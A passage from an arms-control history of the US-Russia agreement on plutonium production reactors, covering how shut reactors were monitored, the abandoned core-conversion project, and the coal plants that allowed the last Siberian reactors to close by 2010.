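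After six days the plutonium would still be inside the fuel and very dilute. If fuel spends three months in the core and the reactor uses 1,000 tons in 300 days of operation, the core holds about 300 tons. Each ton would contain less than 30 grams of plutonium, so an operator who removed the fuel after six days would have to dissolve the whole core to get one significant quantity. An operator who waited the normal three months would need only about 20 tons of fuel. In either case the fuel would have to cool before reprocessing. The IAEA assumes for planning purposes that a state needs one to three months to turn plutonium in used fuel into bomb components.

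The longest acceptable gap between two readings of a seal is then

restart time + time to make 8 kilograms + time to extract and shape it − time the other side needs to respond.

The formula again assumes that the operator starts just after an inspector leaves. The table below allows 30 days for extraction and shaping and another 30 days for a response, so these two terms cancel. The restart times are illustrative.

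| Condition of the reactor | Restart time | Longest gap between readings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the core, crew on site | None | 6 days |
| Fuel removed, equipment intact | 6 months | About 6 months |
| Pumps and controls removed | 2 years | About 2 years |

An inspector would have to visit a paused reactor almost weekly, so a seal that reports by radio or data line would make more sense. If a reactor has stood empty for years, the work needed to restart it provides nearly all of the warning time, and the six days of production hardly matter. Periodic visits could therefore be adequate for the reactors that had closed by 1992, provided that monitors could realistically estimate how long a restart would take.

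A reactor can also move from one row of the table to another without any visible event. GAO notes that the N reactor at Hanford shut in 1987 for safety upgrades after the Chernobyl accident and never ran again. When it stopped, an outside observer would have had no physical evidence that the shutdown was permanent.

### What satellites add

Seals record a restart but may not reveal it for months. Heat can reveal it sooner. At 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, making 8 kilograms of plutonium releases about 8,900 megawatt-days of heat, however slowly the operator works. A reactor at full power that released all its heat into a river would warm about 19 cubic metres of water a second by 20°C. An infrared sensor in orbit can detect a plume of that size against a cold river.

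The American Landsat satellites, whose images are public, measure surface temperature with a resolution of roughly 100 metres. Each one passes over a given place every 16 days, so a pair gives a view every eight days if the sky is clear. A restart at full power could show up within a few weeks. By then the reactor might have made its first 8 kilograms of plutonium, but the operator would probably not have extracted it. If inspectors read the seals only once a year, the images could reveal a restart many months sooner.

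An operator could shrink the plume by running the reactor at low power, but it would then produce plutonium more slowly. At 5 percent of full power, or 80 megawatts, the heat might be mistaken for that of an ordinary heating plant, and the first 8 kilograms of plutonium would take about 111 days to produce.

Detecting a restart by its heat was difficult at the two Siberian sites, because the reactors still running there already warmed the surroundings. To spot a restart of ADE-3, an analyst would have had to notice extra heat next to two running reactors. The Seversk reactors at least stood above ground, with cooling towers nearby, and American Corona satellites had photographed the site by about 1970. The Zheleznogorsk reactors are inside a mountain, so satellites could detect only what came out of it. While the last three reactors ran, seals gave much better evidence than heat about whether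 the reactors near them stayed shut.

### The regime after the last shutdowns

The closures of 2008 and 2010 raised the number of shut Russian reactors from 10 to 13 and ended the flow of new fuel for reprocessing. In July 2008 the International Panel on Fissile Materials put the plutonium made since 1994 at 10 tonnes in Seversk and 8 tonnes in Zheleznogorsk. Rosatom, Minatom's successor, planned to move the Seversk material to Zheleznogorsk. Monitors would then make fewer trips, but they would need to check the tags and seals at both ends of the move to confirm that every container had arrived unopened.

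According to NNSA's *Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement*, a web page archived in May 2009, NNSA was responsible for monitoring on the American side, in cooperation with the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The page described the checks on shut reactors and stored plutonium as current work. However, it still referred to several "operational reactors in Russia" when only one was left, so the text was probably at least a year old.

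The latest dated evidence of the regime is from December 2012, when Fenstermacher became the American co-chair of the PPRA's Joint Implementation and Compliance Commission, according to the National Museum of American Diplomacy. The appointment suggests that Washington still considered the agreement active, but it does not prove that the commission met or that anyone inspected a reactor that year.

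Relations worsened after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reluctant Nonproliferation* reports that Frank Klotz, who headed NNSA from 2014 to 2018, said Russia had stopped cooperating with the agency on many earlier nonproliferation efforts. He was discussing work such as securing nuclear sites and changing reactor fuel. His remarks make a pause in PPRA visits plausible but don't prove there was one.

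Nuclear Engineering International's *Decommissioning plutonium reactors* describes the American reactors and the eight Russian ones at Zheleznogorsk and Seversk as closed and at various stages of decommissioning. Rosatom began decommissioning ADE-2, the last to shut, in 2024. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia begins decommissioning ADE-2 plutonium production reactor*, Rosatom had removed the fuel and put the reactor into "permanent shutdown" mode before announcing the start of decommissioning. It plans to remove the equipment and then use the underground halls for a research reactor cooled by molten salt.

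Removing the equipment would make ADE-2 impossible to restart, and the PPRA would then allow inspections of it to end. But the new reactor would bring staff, power and some heat back into the mountain, which also housed AD and ADE-1. Unless Rosatom has dismantled those two as thoroughly, outside observers would find it harder to interpret activity there, and a visit would be more useful than a satellite image.

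### The end of the disposition agreement

The PPRA kept new plutonium out of weapons but did not require Russia to get rid of it. NNSA expected the material to stay accounted for in secure storage until Russia transferred it to "a disposition regime". The two governments had negotiated such a regime separately in the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000. That agreement took effect in 2011 and committed each government to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium.

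Russia suspended the plutonium disposition agreement by presidential decree in October 2016. It objected that the United States had changed its disposal method without Russian consent, according to Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* (2025). The United States had planned to turn its share into mixed-oxide reactor fuel, but the cost of the fuel plant in South Carolina led it to favour diluting the plutonium and burying it in New Mexico. In 2018 the State Department still called Russia's move a "purported suspension" and maintained that neither side was in violation, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 17*.

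The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, voted to withdraw from the agreement on 8 October 2025. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium Archives* dates the law denouncing it to 27 October. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov gave further reasons for withdrawing that had little to do with plutonium: American sanctions, support for Ukraine, the expansion of NATO and American troops in Eastern Europe. In the United States, the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal year 2026, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, proposed halting the dilution work except where the department had legal obligations to South Carolina, while the department studied whether industry could use the plutonium as fuel.

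The withdrawal did not cancel the PPRA, which is a separate agreement. But it ended the only bilateral arrangement under which the stored plutonium could have left the monitored stock. Russia's promise not to use the material in weapons has no end date, so checking it would now be an open-ended task.

### Whether anyone still inspects

No public source shows that either government has terminated the PPRA. The International Panel on Fissile Materials includes the 1997 agreement in its plutonium library and lists no later act suspending or ending it, though it lists both Russian measures against the disposition agreement. The library is not an official record of treaty status, but Russia announced its other withdrawals and would have had little reason to hide a withdrawal from the PPRA.

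There is also no evidence that inspections continue. NNSA's *Prevent, Counter, and Respond* (2024), a plan for the agency's nonproliferation work, lists the disposition agreement among the most significant international agreements but omits the PPRA. The account of arms-control work in the 2026 budget request does not mention PPRA monitoring either. These omissions are weak evidence that inspections have stopped, because a few visits a year would be a minor item in a budget of more than $2 billion.

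An agreement can also remain legally binding after inspections have stopped. NNSA's 2024 plan cites the example of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia declared it suspended in February 2023. The State Department considered the suspension invalid and Russia still bound by the treaty, but found in January 2024 that Russia was failing to facilitate inspections on its territory. The PPRA is probably still in force, but public sources do not show whether, since 2012, either side has inspected the other's reactors or American monitors have checked the plutonium.

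## Engineering studies of converting the Russian reactors

The PPRA gave Russia until the end of 2000 to convert its last three production reactors to a core that engineers were still designing. No one ever ran a reactor on the new core, so the evidence on conversion comes mostly from calculations in a feasibility study, cost estimates, and an exchange in a technical journal between a Russian regulator and the leader of the American team. These sources are good evidence of what conversion would have required and where the first design was weak, but their figures for the core's safety and plutonium output are predictions.

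### How the new core would work

Core conversion meant removing most of the uranium-238, the source of the plutonium. Uranium enriched to 20 percent has only four uranium-238 atoms for every uranium-235 atom, and uranium enriched to 90 percent has one uranium-238 atom for every nine of uranium-235. The designers planned to replace the solid uranium slugs with aluminium slugs of the same size, with fine particles of enriched uranium dioxide spread through them.

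At steady power, exactly one neutron from each fission causes another fission. In the old core, uranium-238 absorbed most of the others. Without it the chain reaction would grow, so the designers needed other materials to absorb the surplus. *The Feasibility Study of Using Low Enriched Uranium* (Konovalov, Maslov and colleagues, 1998) describes a plan to use boron carbide, which lasts as long as the fuel, and gadolinium, which burns away as the uranium-235 does. Von Hippel and Bunn mention a version with erbium, which absorbs more neutrons as the core heats up and so helps steady the reactor.

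Perry expected conversion to cut plutonium production by a factor of at least 10 to 100, which would have left the three reactors producing up to 150 kilograms a year. That is nearly 19 of the IAEA's significant quantities, so the converted reactors would still have needed monitoring, although their plutonium would have been less suited to weapons.

The new fuel would also have resisted corrosion well enough for Minatom to store it without reprocessing. The storage ponds still needed upgrading, partly to prevent a chain reaction, because the new fuel would be enriched.

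Engineers at Seversk had been considering conversion since 1988, according to Dmitriev (1998) in *Conversion of the Russian Plutonium Production Reactors*. They first looked at fuel from Russia's ordinary power reactors. With that fuel, the channels would have held so much water that losing it would have sped up the chain reaction, a fault these reactors shared with Chernobyl's. The long fuel assemblies would also have had to come out through the top of the reactor, whereas the existing slugs drop into a water-filled bunker below. Aluminium-based slugs fitted the existing equipment, and the operators already knew them. About 100 channels in each reactor held weapon-grade uranium in this form, which evened out the power across the core.

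### The 1995 study and the rising cost

In late 1992 staff of the Kurchatov Institute, a Moscow nuclear research centre, raised the idea of conversion with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US energy department laboratory near Hanford. PNNL staff and other contractors had relevant experience, having twice changed the fuel of Hanford's N reactor. But the heads of the energy department and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission were reluctant to share responsibility for keeping such dangerous reactors running. The Russian reactors had no containment building or emergency cooling system.

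The high price of replacement power plants led US officials to consider converting the reactors instead. In 1995 the United States paid $4.9 million for joint studies, which the two institutes finished in December. The institutes estimated that conversion would take about four years and cost $160 million, with the United States paying half.

The Kurchatov Institute proposed cutting the reactors to between a quarter and a third of full power, so that the fuel would not melt if the cooling water escaped. Dmitriev, who worked for the Russian nuclear regulator, calculated that many of the aluminium channel tubes would burst anyway. Water would then reach the hot graphite, and the steam could lift the reactor's lid, as had happened at Chernobyl. At a meeting in Washington in November 1995, a month before the study ended, the engineers decided to use zirconium alloy tubes instead.

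By the end of 1999 the estimated cost to the United States had risen from $80 million to $335 million. Von Hippel and Bunn attribute the increase to two causes, each of which roughly doubled the US cost: the Russian government decided after the financial crash of August 1998 that it could not pay its half, and the estimate for the whole project doubled.

The second increase may be partly due to a gap in the original estimate. An unnamed official said in *New US Budget Dumps Conversion of Russian Plutonium Reactors* (Digges 2002) that the estimate had left out about $100 million for the new fuel, which would explain more than half of the $175 million rise in the project's total cost. The official also said that the Russians had never done a good feasibility study, but this seems to understate American responsibility, since PNNL had also worked on the 1995 study.

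The project also lost nearly a year while the Pentagon and the energy department disputed who would control it. As of October 1998, the schedule Konovalov and colleagues presented was to convert one reactor in October 2000 and the other two in July 2001. Even on that schedule, two of the three reactors would have missed the PPRA deadline.

The same schedule assumed that the reactors would close in 2007 and 2008, which left about 20 reactor-years of operation after conversion. Conversion would therefore cost $8 million per reactor-year if the total were $160 million, and nearly $17 million if it were $335 million. Longer reactor lives would have lowered the cost per reactor-year, but no one knew how long the reactors would last. *Conversion of Russian Plutonium Production Reactors* (1998), an editor's note in Science & Global Security, reports that recent inspections had raised the expected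 remaining life from about five years to between ten and fifteen.

### The dispute over the fuel

The Russian project managers wanted to use weapon-grade uranium, enriched to about 90 percent. They expected the regulator to license it quickly because the reactors already used some. Weapon-grade uranium would also leave less plutonium in the used fuel. Some American officials preferred low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains less than 20 percent uranium-235 and is unsuitable for a practical bomb.

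Von Hippel and Bunn thought that weapon-grade uranium fuel would be worse than the plutonium it replaced. A bomb maker can use highly enriched uranium in a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium into another. This design doesn't work with plutonium, and it is so simple that the United States did not test it before using it on Hiroshima. The plutonium also travelled only a short distance inside a guarded site, whereas trucks or trains would have had to carry the new fuel hundreds of miles from the factory.

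Perry estimates that the three converted reactors would have needed three tons of highly enriched uranium a year, and Konovalov and colleagues estimate six. Much of the difference could come from different assumptions about how much of the uranium-235 in the fuel would fission. At full power for 300 days a year, the reactors would fission about 1.5 tonnes of uranium-235. They would need about 5.6 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year if 30 percent of the uranium-235 in each slug fissioned, and about 3.5 tonnes if 45 to 50 percent did.

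The IAEA sets a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium at 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. Three to six tonnes would hold 100 to 200 significant quantities, about as many as the reactors were producing in plutonium. Each slug would have contained only about 12 to 25 grams of uranium, so a thief would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 slugs for a bomb, but the factory would have had to make and ship hundreds of thousands every year.

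Critics also worried that the used fuel, which would still contain a lot of highly enriched uranium, would give Minatom a reason to keep reprocessing. According to Perry, the reply was that recovering the uranium would need a special new plant and would make little economic sense.

In 1996 the American agencies agreed to develop both fuels and choose later, but the Pentagon's project managers quietly dropped LEU. The change came to light slowly. When Tom Cochran, an arms-control physicist, asked at a White House briefing in autumn 1997 which fuel the project had chosen, he was told that this was a technical question, not a policy one.

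PNNL defended the use of weapon-grade fuel in a draft report of February 1997. PNNL calculated that LEU would either delay the project by two years or add $60 million to its cost, and that the fuel would cost $40 million more over eight years. Von Hippel and Bunn obtained the draft after some difficulty and challenged its figures. The energy department then turned to Argonne National Laboratory, which had been converting research reactors to LEU since 1978.

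Argonne paid for the 1998 study by Konovalov and colleagues, who came from Minatom, the Seversk combine and two Russian institutes. One of the institutes, Kurchatov, had developed the weapon-grade design. They found that the reactors could use LEU with no change except to the fuel, in which uranium dioxide would take up 12 percent of the volume instead of 2.5 percent. They also found no significant difference in fuel-cycle cost if Russia stored the used fuel, although the cost of reprocessing it was still uncertain. The first reactor could start on LEU in March 2002 if the factory began making fuel before the tests ended, or in December 2002 if it waited.

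Those dates are 17 and 26 months later than the October 2000 start planned for weapon-grade fuel. PNNL was therefore about right on the delay, but the Russian study did not support PNNL's claim about fuel costs. The Pentagon had also caused much of the delay by failing to develop both fuels from the start.

In 1999 the US government decided to load weapon-grade fuel first and consider a second conversion to LEU fuel once it was ready. Minatom would have had little reason to convert the reactors twice. By September 2000 the project had abandoned weapon-grade fuel. Its Russian chief designer now said that LEU would be far cheaper and would slow the graphite swelling that limited the reactors' lives.

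### The safety dispute

Because the converted reactors would serve only civilian purposes, Russian law required them to have a licence from the nuclear regulator, Gosatomnadzor (GAN). Dmitriev, a senior GAN official, had previously been responsible for the two reactors at Seversk and had supervised their safety upgrades after Chernobyl. He objected to the Kurchatov Institute's design, which placed an absorber slug after every four or seven fuel slugs in the same channel.

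His main concern was whether the control rods could keep such a core shut down. Reactivity, measured in percent, describes how strongly a chain reaction tends to grow. After a shutdown, the core gains reactivity as the graphite cools and some neutron-absorbing fission products decay. The rods have to cancel this gain and leave a reserve.

Dmitriev proposed hollow (annular) fuel slugs with an absorber rod through the middle and water flowing on both sides of the fuel. Darrell Newman, who managed the project at PNNL, defended the alternating slugs in *Comments on Alexander Dmitriev's Paper* (1998). Their figures, in percent, compare as follows.

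| | Alternating slugs, according to Dmitriev | Annular slugs, according to Dmitriev | Alternating slugs with partial refuelling, according to Newman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity the rods can cancel | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gain as the core cools | 5 to 7 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gain as fission products decay | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Reserve the rules require | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left over | −1.5 to 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Newman gave his margin as 3.5 percent because he did not subtract the required reserve. He blamed the problem on the plan to load the whole core at once and run it for up to two years, during which the fuel and absorbers would burn at different rates. Replacing a third of the fuel every eight months would keep the reactivity steadier.

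His solution looks weaker once burning is included. Newman expected the reactivity to vary by 3 percent between refuellings, while Dmitriev expected no more than about 1.5 percent with annular fuel. If the rods had to cover this variation as well, the annular design would have 0.5 percent left over and Newman's would fall short by 0.5 percent. Dmitriev put the overall uncertainty at about 0.5 percent, so even his own design had little to spare. Experiments could settle only part of the argument, because engineers could test the new core cold with fresh fuel but not hot with partly burned fuel.

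Dmitriev also warned that fuel in the middle of the core would burn fastest, so power would fall there and rise at the top and bottom. The control rods entered only from above, so they could do little about the rise at the bottom. Annular fuel would have more surface in contact with water, giving it 1.5 to 2 times the margin before boiling. Operators could also replace the absorber rods while the reactor was running.

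Newman answered that this would allow the same kind of loading mistakes that Dmitriev feared in other designs. Annular fuel would also be new to these reactors, and the project had no time for unfamiliar fuel. Newman found it unusual for a regulator to criticise a design before receiving the documents, and noted that Dmitriev had been responsible for the study of the annular design at Seversk. This was a fair point, because Dmitriev was judging a competing design.

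Newman wrote that all the issues Dmitriev had raised about reactivity "are valid", although von Hippel and Bunn describe the reply as a dismissal of Dmitriev's concerns. According to the editor's note in *Conversion of Russian Plutonium Production Reactors*, everyone seemed to agree that the Kurchatov design would need more control rods, and disagreed only about the cost and the time. But in October 1998 Konovalov and colleagues still presented the absorbers as a way to avoid adding rods.

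They also expected that losing the cooling water would slow the chain reaction in a converted reactor running above 30 percent of its rated power. This expectation did not cover low power, at which the Chernobyl reactor had been running before it exploded.

In September 1999 Dmitriev complained to the Pentagon and the energy department that the safety analyses he was receiving were inadequate. According to Bleek's *U.S., Russia Reassess Reactor Conversion Agreement*, Russian regulators told American officials the same month that the reactors were in such poor condition that conversion could lead to an accident like Chernobyl. A year later the designers adopted annular fuel with absorber rods through the middle. GAN approved of the approach, but the licensing process had to start almost from the beginning.

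### How monitors would have checked a converted reactor

The monitoring plan covered both the fuel and how long it stayed in the core. According to the White House fact sheet in Disarmament Diplomacy, American monitors would measure random samples of fresh fuel to confirm it was the agreed type. They would also install devices in the fuel discharge areas to detect any unscheduled unloading.

Monitors could handle fresh fuel easily because it is only weakly radioactive, and they could measure its enrichment with a gamma-ray detector. Watching the discharge areas also made sense because used slugs fell into a bunker below the reactor. If Russia had loaded the whole core at once, any discharge during the following months would have been suspicious. Newman's partial refuelling would have given monitors more discharges to check.

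However, the published summary does not mention checks on the absorbers. A converted core would still have the surplus neutrons that used to make plutonium. If an operator replaced some absorbers with uranium-238, those neutrons would make plutonium again, even if every piece of fuel passed inspection. The American reactors at Savannah River made plutonium in much this way, with highly enriched fuel and separate uranium targets.

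Annular fuel would have made this gap more serious. In one version of Dmitriev's design, operators could pull the absorber rods out through the top of a running reactor, far from the devices in the discharge area. Monitors would also have had to sample the absorbers and watch the top of the reactor. The detailed annex may have provided for this, but the negotiators finished it years before the designers switched to annular fuel.

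Monitoring would also have required regular access to working reactors. Perry reports that in late 1994 Russia refused an American request to visit them, but agreed to technical visits in 1995. Konovalov and colleagues include a photograph of American inspectors standing on top of ADE-2 while it ran at full power. Russia could therefore accept occasional visits, but monitoring a converted reactor would have required permanent equipment and years of repeated inspections.

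### Why the project ended

In December 1999 Russian officials told an American delegation that they were considering abandoning conversion. A month later, Bleek reports, they asked the United States to stop spending on it while the two sides studied conventional power plants. By then the plants looked no more expensive than conversion. Minatom also risked spending the American money on reactors that might run for only a few more years, and then having none left to replace their heat.

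The designers tried to answer this by arguing that LEU and annular fuel could extend the reactors' lives by as much as 20 years. That prospect worried von Hippel and Bunn, because even the improved reactors would have fallen far short of modern safety standards.

Cost, licensing and the age of the reactors ended the project before anyone could try the monitoring plan, so neither its failure nor the 1997 agreement is evidence of whether monitors can verify a converted plant. The record better supports the narrower point that changing what a plant makes can be a major engineering project, and that a safety regulator with good reasons can stop it. GAO found that the United States spent about $42.5 million exploring conversion between fiscal years 1994 and 2001.

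## Replacing the heat and power: why the last reactors ran until 2010

After the conversion project failed, the three reactors could close only if something else heated the cities. The American programme that paid for the replacement plants, Elimination of Weapons-Grade Plutonium Production (EWGPP), started in 2003, and the last reactor closed in 2010. This is a single case, and the agencies that ran the programme wrote much of the record, so their dates and contract values are more reliable than their explanations of why the work went well or badly.

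### What the cities needed

Von Hippel and Bunn estimated that a quarter of a million people depended on reactor heat. They put the population of Seversk at about 120,000 and that of Zheleznogorsk at about 70,000, which leaves about 60,000 people in Tomsk, 15 kilometres from Seversk. A US announcement, published by Scoop as *U.S. Russia Move Toward Closing Plutonium Reactors*, put the number at "several hundred thousand" in the two closed cities alone, which is more than their combined population of roughly 190,000 by von Hippel and Bunn's figures.

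Heat was harder to replace than electricity. A city can buy electricity from distant power stations through the grid, but hot water cools on the way, so a heating network needs a source nearby. Bellona gives the planned capacity of the Zheleznogorsk replacement plant as 117 megawatts of electricity and 660 gigacalories of heat. The heat figure only makes sense as an hourly rate, which comes to about 770 megawatts. Electric heaters with the same output would need more than six times the plant's planned electrical output. ADE-2 was still the city's main source of both heat and electricity when operators refuelled it in November 2005, according to Bellona (2005).

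The cities also stood to lose jobs, as NNSA acknowledged, but its agreement with Russia did not cover retraining or new businesses. Switzerland helped to organise a conference on such projects in February 2005, which eleven countries attended, but each donor would have needed a separate agreement with Rosatom. The Siberian Chemical Combine expected to lay off about 370 people when the Seversk reactors closed, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russia Fissile Material and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Chronology* (2009), which draws largely on Russian press reports. The combine's managers and union leaders planned to retrain these workers and hoped that a new nuclear power station nearby would create more jobs.

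### The estimates of the 1990s

The American effort began in autumn 1993, when Evgeny Velikhov, the director of the Kurchatov Institute, took an idea to von Hippel, who was then working at the White House. A Russian manufacturer of engines for supersonic bombers wanted to make gas-turbine generators, and its managers thought they could retool for about $25 million. Velikhov expected Gazprom, the national gas company, to pay for installing the turbines in the two cities because it wanted to enter the electricity business. Von Hippel suggested the plan to one of Gore's staff. About a week later, Gore and Chernomyrdin agreed to explore closing the reactors.

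In March 1994 it turned out that Gazprom wanted the United States to pay about $360 million for the turbines and new pipelines to Tomsk. Zheleznogorsk did not seem to have a gas option, so it would need an unfinished coal plant to be completed for another $300 million. That brought the total to almost $700 million, and later estimates for fossil-fuel plants reached $1 billion.

Many customers in Russia did not pay their electricity bills, and von Hippel and Bunn write that neither Russian nor foreign investors were interested in new power plants there. The US government considered the price too high.

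Local and regional governments were willing to accept coal and oil, but Minatom insisted that the two countries also study nuclear replacements, for which estimates ranged from $1 billion to $3 billion. A joint American and Russian team reported in December 1995 that nuclear plants would cost about $1.4 billion and take longer to build than fossil-fuel ones. Minatom had reason to prefer nuclear plants. It owned the reactors and dominated the closed cities, and a coal plant might have put the heat supply and some of the jobs under someone else's control.

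### Why Minatom changed its mind

In the winter of 1999–2000, Minatom officials surprised the Americans by proposing coal plants, which they had earlier opposed. Coal plants would solve the heating problem for the long term, while converted reactors might have lasted only a few more years.

The officials said they could replace the reactors for no more than the $335 million that conversion was by then expected to cost the United States. That was between a third and a half of the earlier estimates for fossil-fuel plants. Part of the reduction came from leaving out Tomsk, which would have to pay to replace the heat it got from Seversk. The programme could then refurbish existing coal plants in Seversk instead of building a new one.

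The closed cities ruled out natural gas because Gazprom preferred exporting its gas to selling it at low Russian prices, and was inclined to cut off customers who did not pay.

In September 2000 the two governments agreed in principle that fossil fuel could compete with converting the reactors at Seversk. They put off the decision on Zheleznogorsk until December because Minatom wanted an expensive new coal plant there. Researchers at the Moscow Center for Energy Efficiency, funded by an American foundation, had studied how much heat Zheleznogorsk used and could save, and concluded that refurbishing and expanding its existing fossil-fuel plants might be enough. Von Hippel and Bunn suggest that no one had previously compared the cost of saving energy with the cost of new supply in the nuclear cities, because the state heavily subsidised heat and electricity.

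They used the study to argue for more outside review of government programmes. Its conclusion was tentative, but the possible saving was large. NNSA later estimated the cost of the new Zheleznogorsk plant at $570.5 million, about 60 percent of the programme's total cost. The two governments went ahead with the new plant, so no one learned whether the cheaper option would have heated the city adequately.

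Congress then delayed the work. The defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2001 barred the Pentagon from paying for fossil-fuel plants, and Congress gave the energy department no money for them. The energy department eventually took over the programme, but the Pentagon did not finish transferring the funds until May 2003, according to *Elimination of Weapons-Grade Plutonium Production Program*, a review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. That was 32 months after the agreement in principle on Seversk.

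### Building the two plants

The Department of Energy (2003) announced in May that it expected to sign final contracts with two American companies by the end of June. Washington Group International would oversee the work at Seversk, and Raytheon Technical Services the work at Zheleznogorsk. Russian companies would do the building under Rosatomstroi, the main Russian contractor. The Americans expected the work to take about five years at Seversk and eight at Zheleznogorsk.

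Seversk already had a coal-fired heat and power plant from the 1950s. In December 2004 NNSA signed a $285 million contract to refurbish it (NNSA, *U.S. Signs Contract As Part of Effort to Permanently Shut Down Plutonium*, 2004). The contract covered replacing seven boilers, refurbishing two and adding one, installing three turbine-generator sets, and completing the fuel supply system. The refurbished plant would supply 235 megawatts of electricity as well as heat. The work was due to be completed in December 2008.

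Planners at Zheleznogorsk hoped to use a half-built plant in the neighbouring town of Sosnovoborsk. Builders had left the site in 1992, and Bellona reported that an inspection was disappointing. NNSA decided to demolish most of the buildings and equipment because they did not meet modern standards. The new plant would need boilers, a turbine, fuel and ash handling equipment, and a hot-water pipeline to Zheleznogorsk, about six miles away.

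In early 2004 the Russian side still expected the Sosnovoborsk plant to open in 2007. Two years later, Rosatom, the regional government and the federal energy agency had not settled who would own it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes this dispute as the main obstacle to receiving $40 million of the programme's money. In February 2006 the head of Rosatom, Sergey Kiriyenko, and the regional governor agreed to cut the construction time from 67 months to 48. If construction began that spring, a 67-month schedule would have ended in late 2011, close to NNSA's target, and a 48-month schedule in spring 2010, when ADE-2 closed.

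The American budget also limited how fast the replacement plants could be built. NNSA first planned to spend a steady $50 million a year, and at that rate the two plants would have taken 19 years to pay for. It then changed the plan to match the rise and fall of construction costs, and asked for $132 million for fiscal year 2006, three times the previous year's allocation. The same budget fully funded Seversk, but finishing Zheleznogorsk in 2011 depended on raising $100 million from other countries in fiscal years 2005 and 2006.

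In 2005, Congress authorized the Energy Department to accept foreign money. Britain agreed to contribute $20 million, according to NNSA, and Canada promised 9 million Canadian dollars, then worth about $7 million. The Netherlands also contributed. The British and Canadian pledges covered about a quarter of the target, so the United States probably paid most of the remainder.

The United States paid Russian subcontractors only after inspectors had confirmed that the work was complete and met the contract. This gave the contractors a reason to build the plants properly, but it did not oblige Rosatom to close the reactors, so NNSA linked the main steps towards shutdown to construction milestones. Rosatom issued decrees in early 2005 that listed the steps, and a joint working group began meeting in December 2006 to compare progress on the reactors with progress on the plants. If either side missed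 a milestone, NNSA had to notify the deputy secretary of energy.

OMB rated the programme "effective" but gave it no credit on whether its design was free of major flaws, because success depended on Russian actions that the programme office could not control. Much of the evidence for the "effective" rating came from the programme's own plans and reports. The criticism is more persuasive because an agency had little reason to volunteer it.

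### What the replacement cost

Published figures for the programme differ by hundreds of millions of dollars because they count different things.

In 2002 the energy department estimated the cost at no more than $470 million. By 2005 the estimate had roughly doubled, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies attributes to Russian inflation, rising labour costs and contractor fees. NNSA's 2006 figures were $387 million for Seversk and $570.5 million for Zheleznogorsk, a total of $957.5 million including the American contractors' management costs. OMB credited design changes and a narrower scope with saving about $100 million on each project, so the estimates had probably once been even higher.

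*Seversk plutonium reactors to shut down ahead of schedule* (Digges, 2008) reported an American commitment of $926 million, and *Russian Plutonium-Producing Reactors Closed* (Bunnell) gave the same amount. This is $31.5 million less than NNSA's total. The British and Canadian pledges account for $27 million of the gap, and the Dutch contribution might account for much of the rest. The $926 million therefore looks like the American share of the 2006 estimate.

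Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor*, published the day ADE-2 closed, gives the lowest of the later figures, $728 million in American funding for the two plants. It cites "earlier reports" but doesn't date them. The figure may cover only money spent by some earlier point, or only construction contracts. At Seversk the main contract was 74 percent of the estimated project cost, and the same percentage of the full $957.5 million would be about $705 million, close to Interfax's figure.

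| Figure | Date | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $470 million | 2002 | First energy department estimate for both plants |
| $957.5 million | 2006 | Both plants, including management costs and foreign contributions |
| $926 million | 2008 | American commitment |
| $728 million | 2010 | American money already spent, or construction contracts only |

The $926 million commitment is the best available figure for the price of replacing the reactors, though it is not an audited final cost. It is nearly three times Minatom's 1999–2000 estimate for fossil-fuel plants, and within the range of $700 million to $1 billion that the United States had found too expensive in the mid-1990s. Adjusted for US inflation, $700 million in 1994 was worth about $950 million in 2006. The plants were different, and the earlier plan included gas pipelines to Tomsk, but waiting does not seem to have saved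 the United States much money.

### The last three closures

Procurement delays in Russia had put the Seversk project about three months behind schedule by September 2004, but OMB reported that it had caught up by early 2005. By December 2007 the coal plant was supplying enough heat for the operators to run the two reactors alternately, which NNSA said had halved their plutonium output. A new boiler took over ADE-4's heat production around January 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *One plutonium producer closed, another in June*.

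The operators permanently shut down ADE-4 on 20 April 2008, in a four-minute procedure. ADE-5 followed on 5 June, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia ends plutonium production in Seversk* (2008). The first closure came eight months before the December 2008 target, as NNSA's *Russian Weapons-Grade Plutonium Reactor Shut Down Ahead of Schedule* (2008) reported, but the 1994 agreement had called for both reactors to close by 2000.

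Seversk finished early largely because it already had a coal plant, so each new or repaired boiler could take over part of the reactors' load as soon as it was ready. Bellona (2008) reported that the plant was ready to replace the first reactor in April 2008, although the full refurbishment would not be complete until June. Repairs were still under way in late May.

The season probably also influenced the timing. A December closure would have meant switching the city's heat supply in the middle of the Siberian winter. Closing the reactors in April and June gave the operators the whole summer to finish and test the coal plant before demand rose again. The reactors' safety certificates allowed both to run until 2010, so they did not force the early dates.

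When the two governments reopened the fossil-fuel option in 2000, some supporters of conversion warned that Minatom might keep the reactors running even after it had new plants. But at Seversk, Rosatom closed both reactors before the agreed date and before workers had finished all the repairs. The military no longer wanted the plutonium, and once coal heat was available, the reactors had lost their main remaining use. The early closures are good evidence that the need for heat had kept the reactors open, though Rosatom also risked losing American money for the second plant.

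Zheleznogorsk had to wait for a completely new plant. In July 2008 NNSA thought ADE-2 could close in autumn 2009, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Zheleznogorsk reactor shutdown schedule* (2008). The operators stopped the reactor at the end of May 2009, officially for maintenance. They could restart it in September if the replacement plant was not ready, according to the panel's *Plutonium production reactor in Zheleznogorsk shut down*. The final shutdown came on 15 April 2010, at the end of another heating season, so the reactor had evidently run for one more winter.

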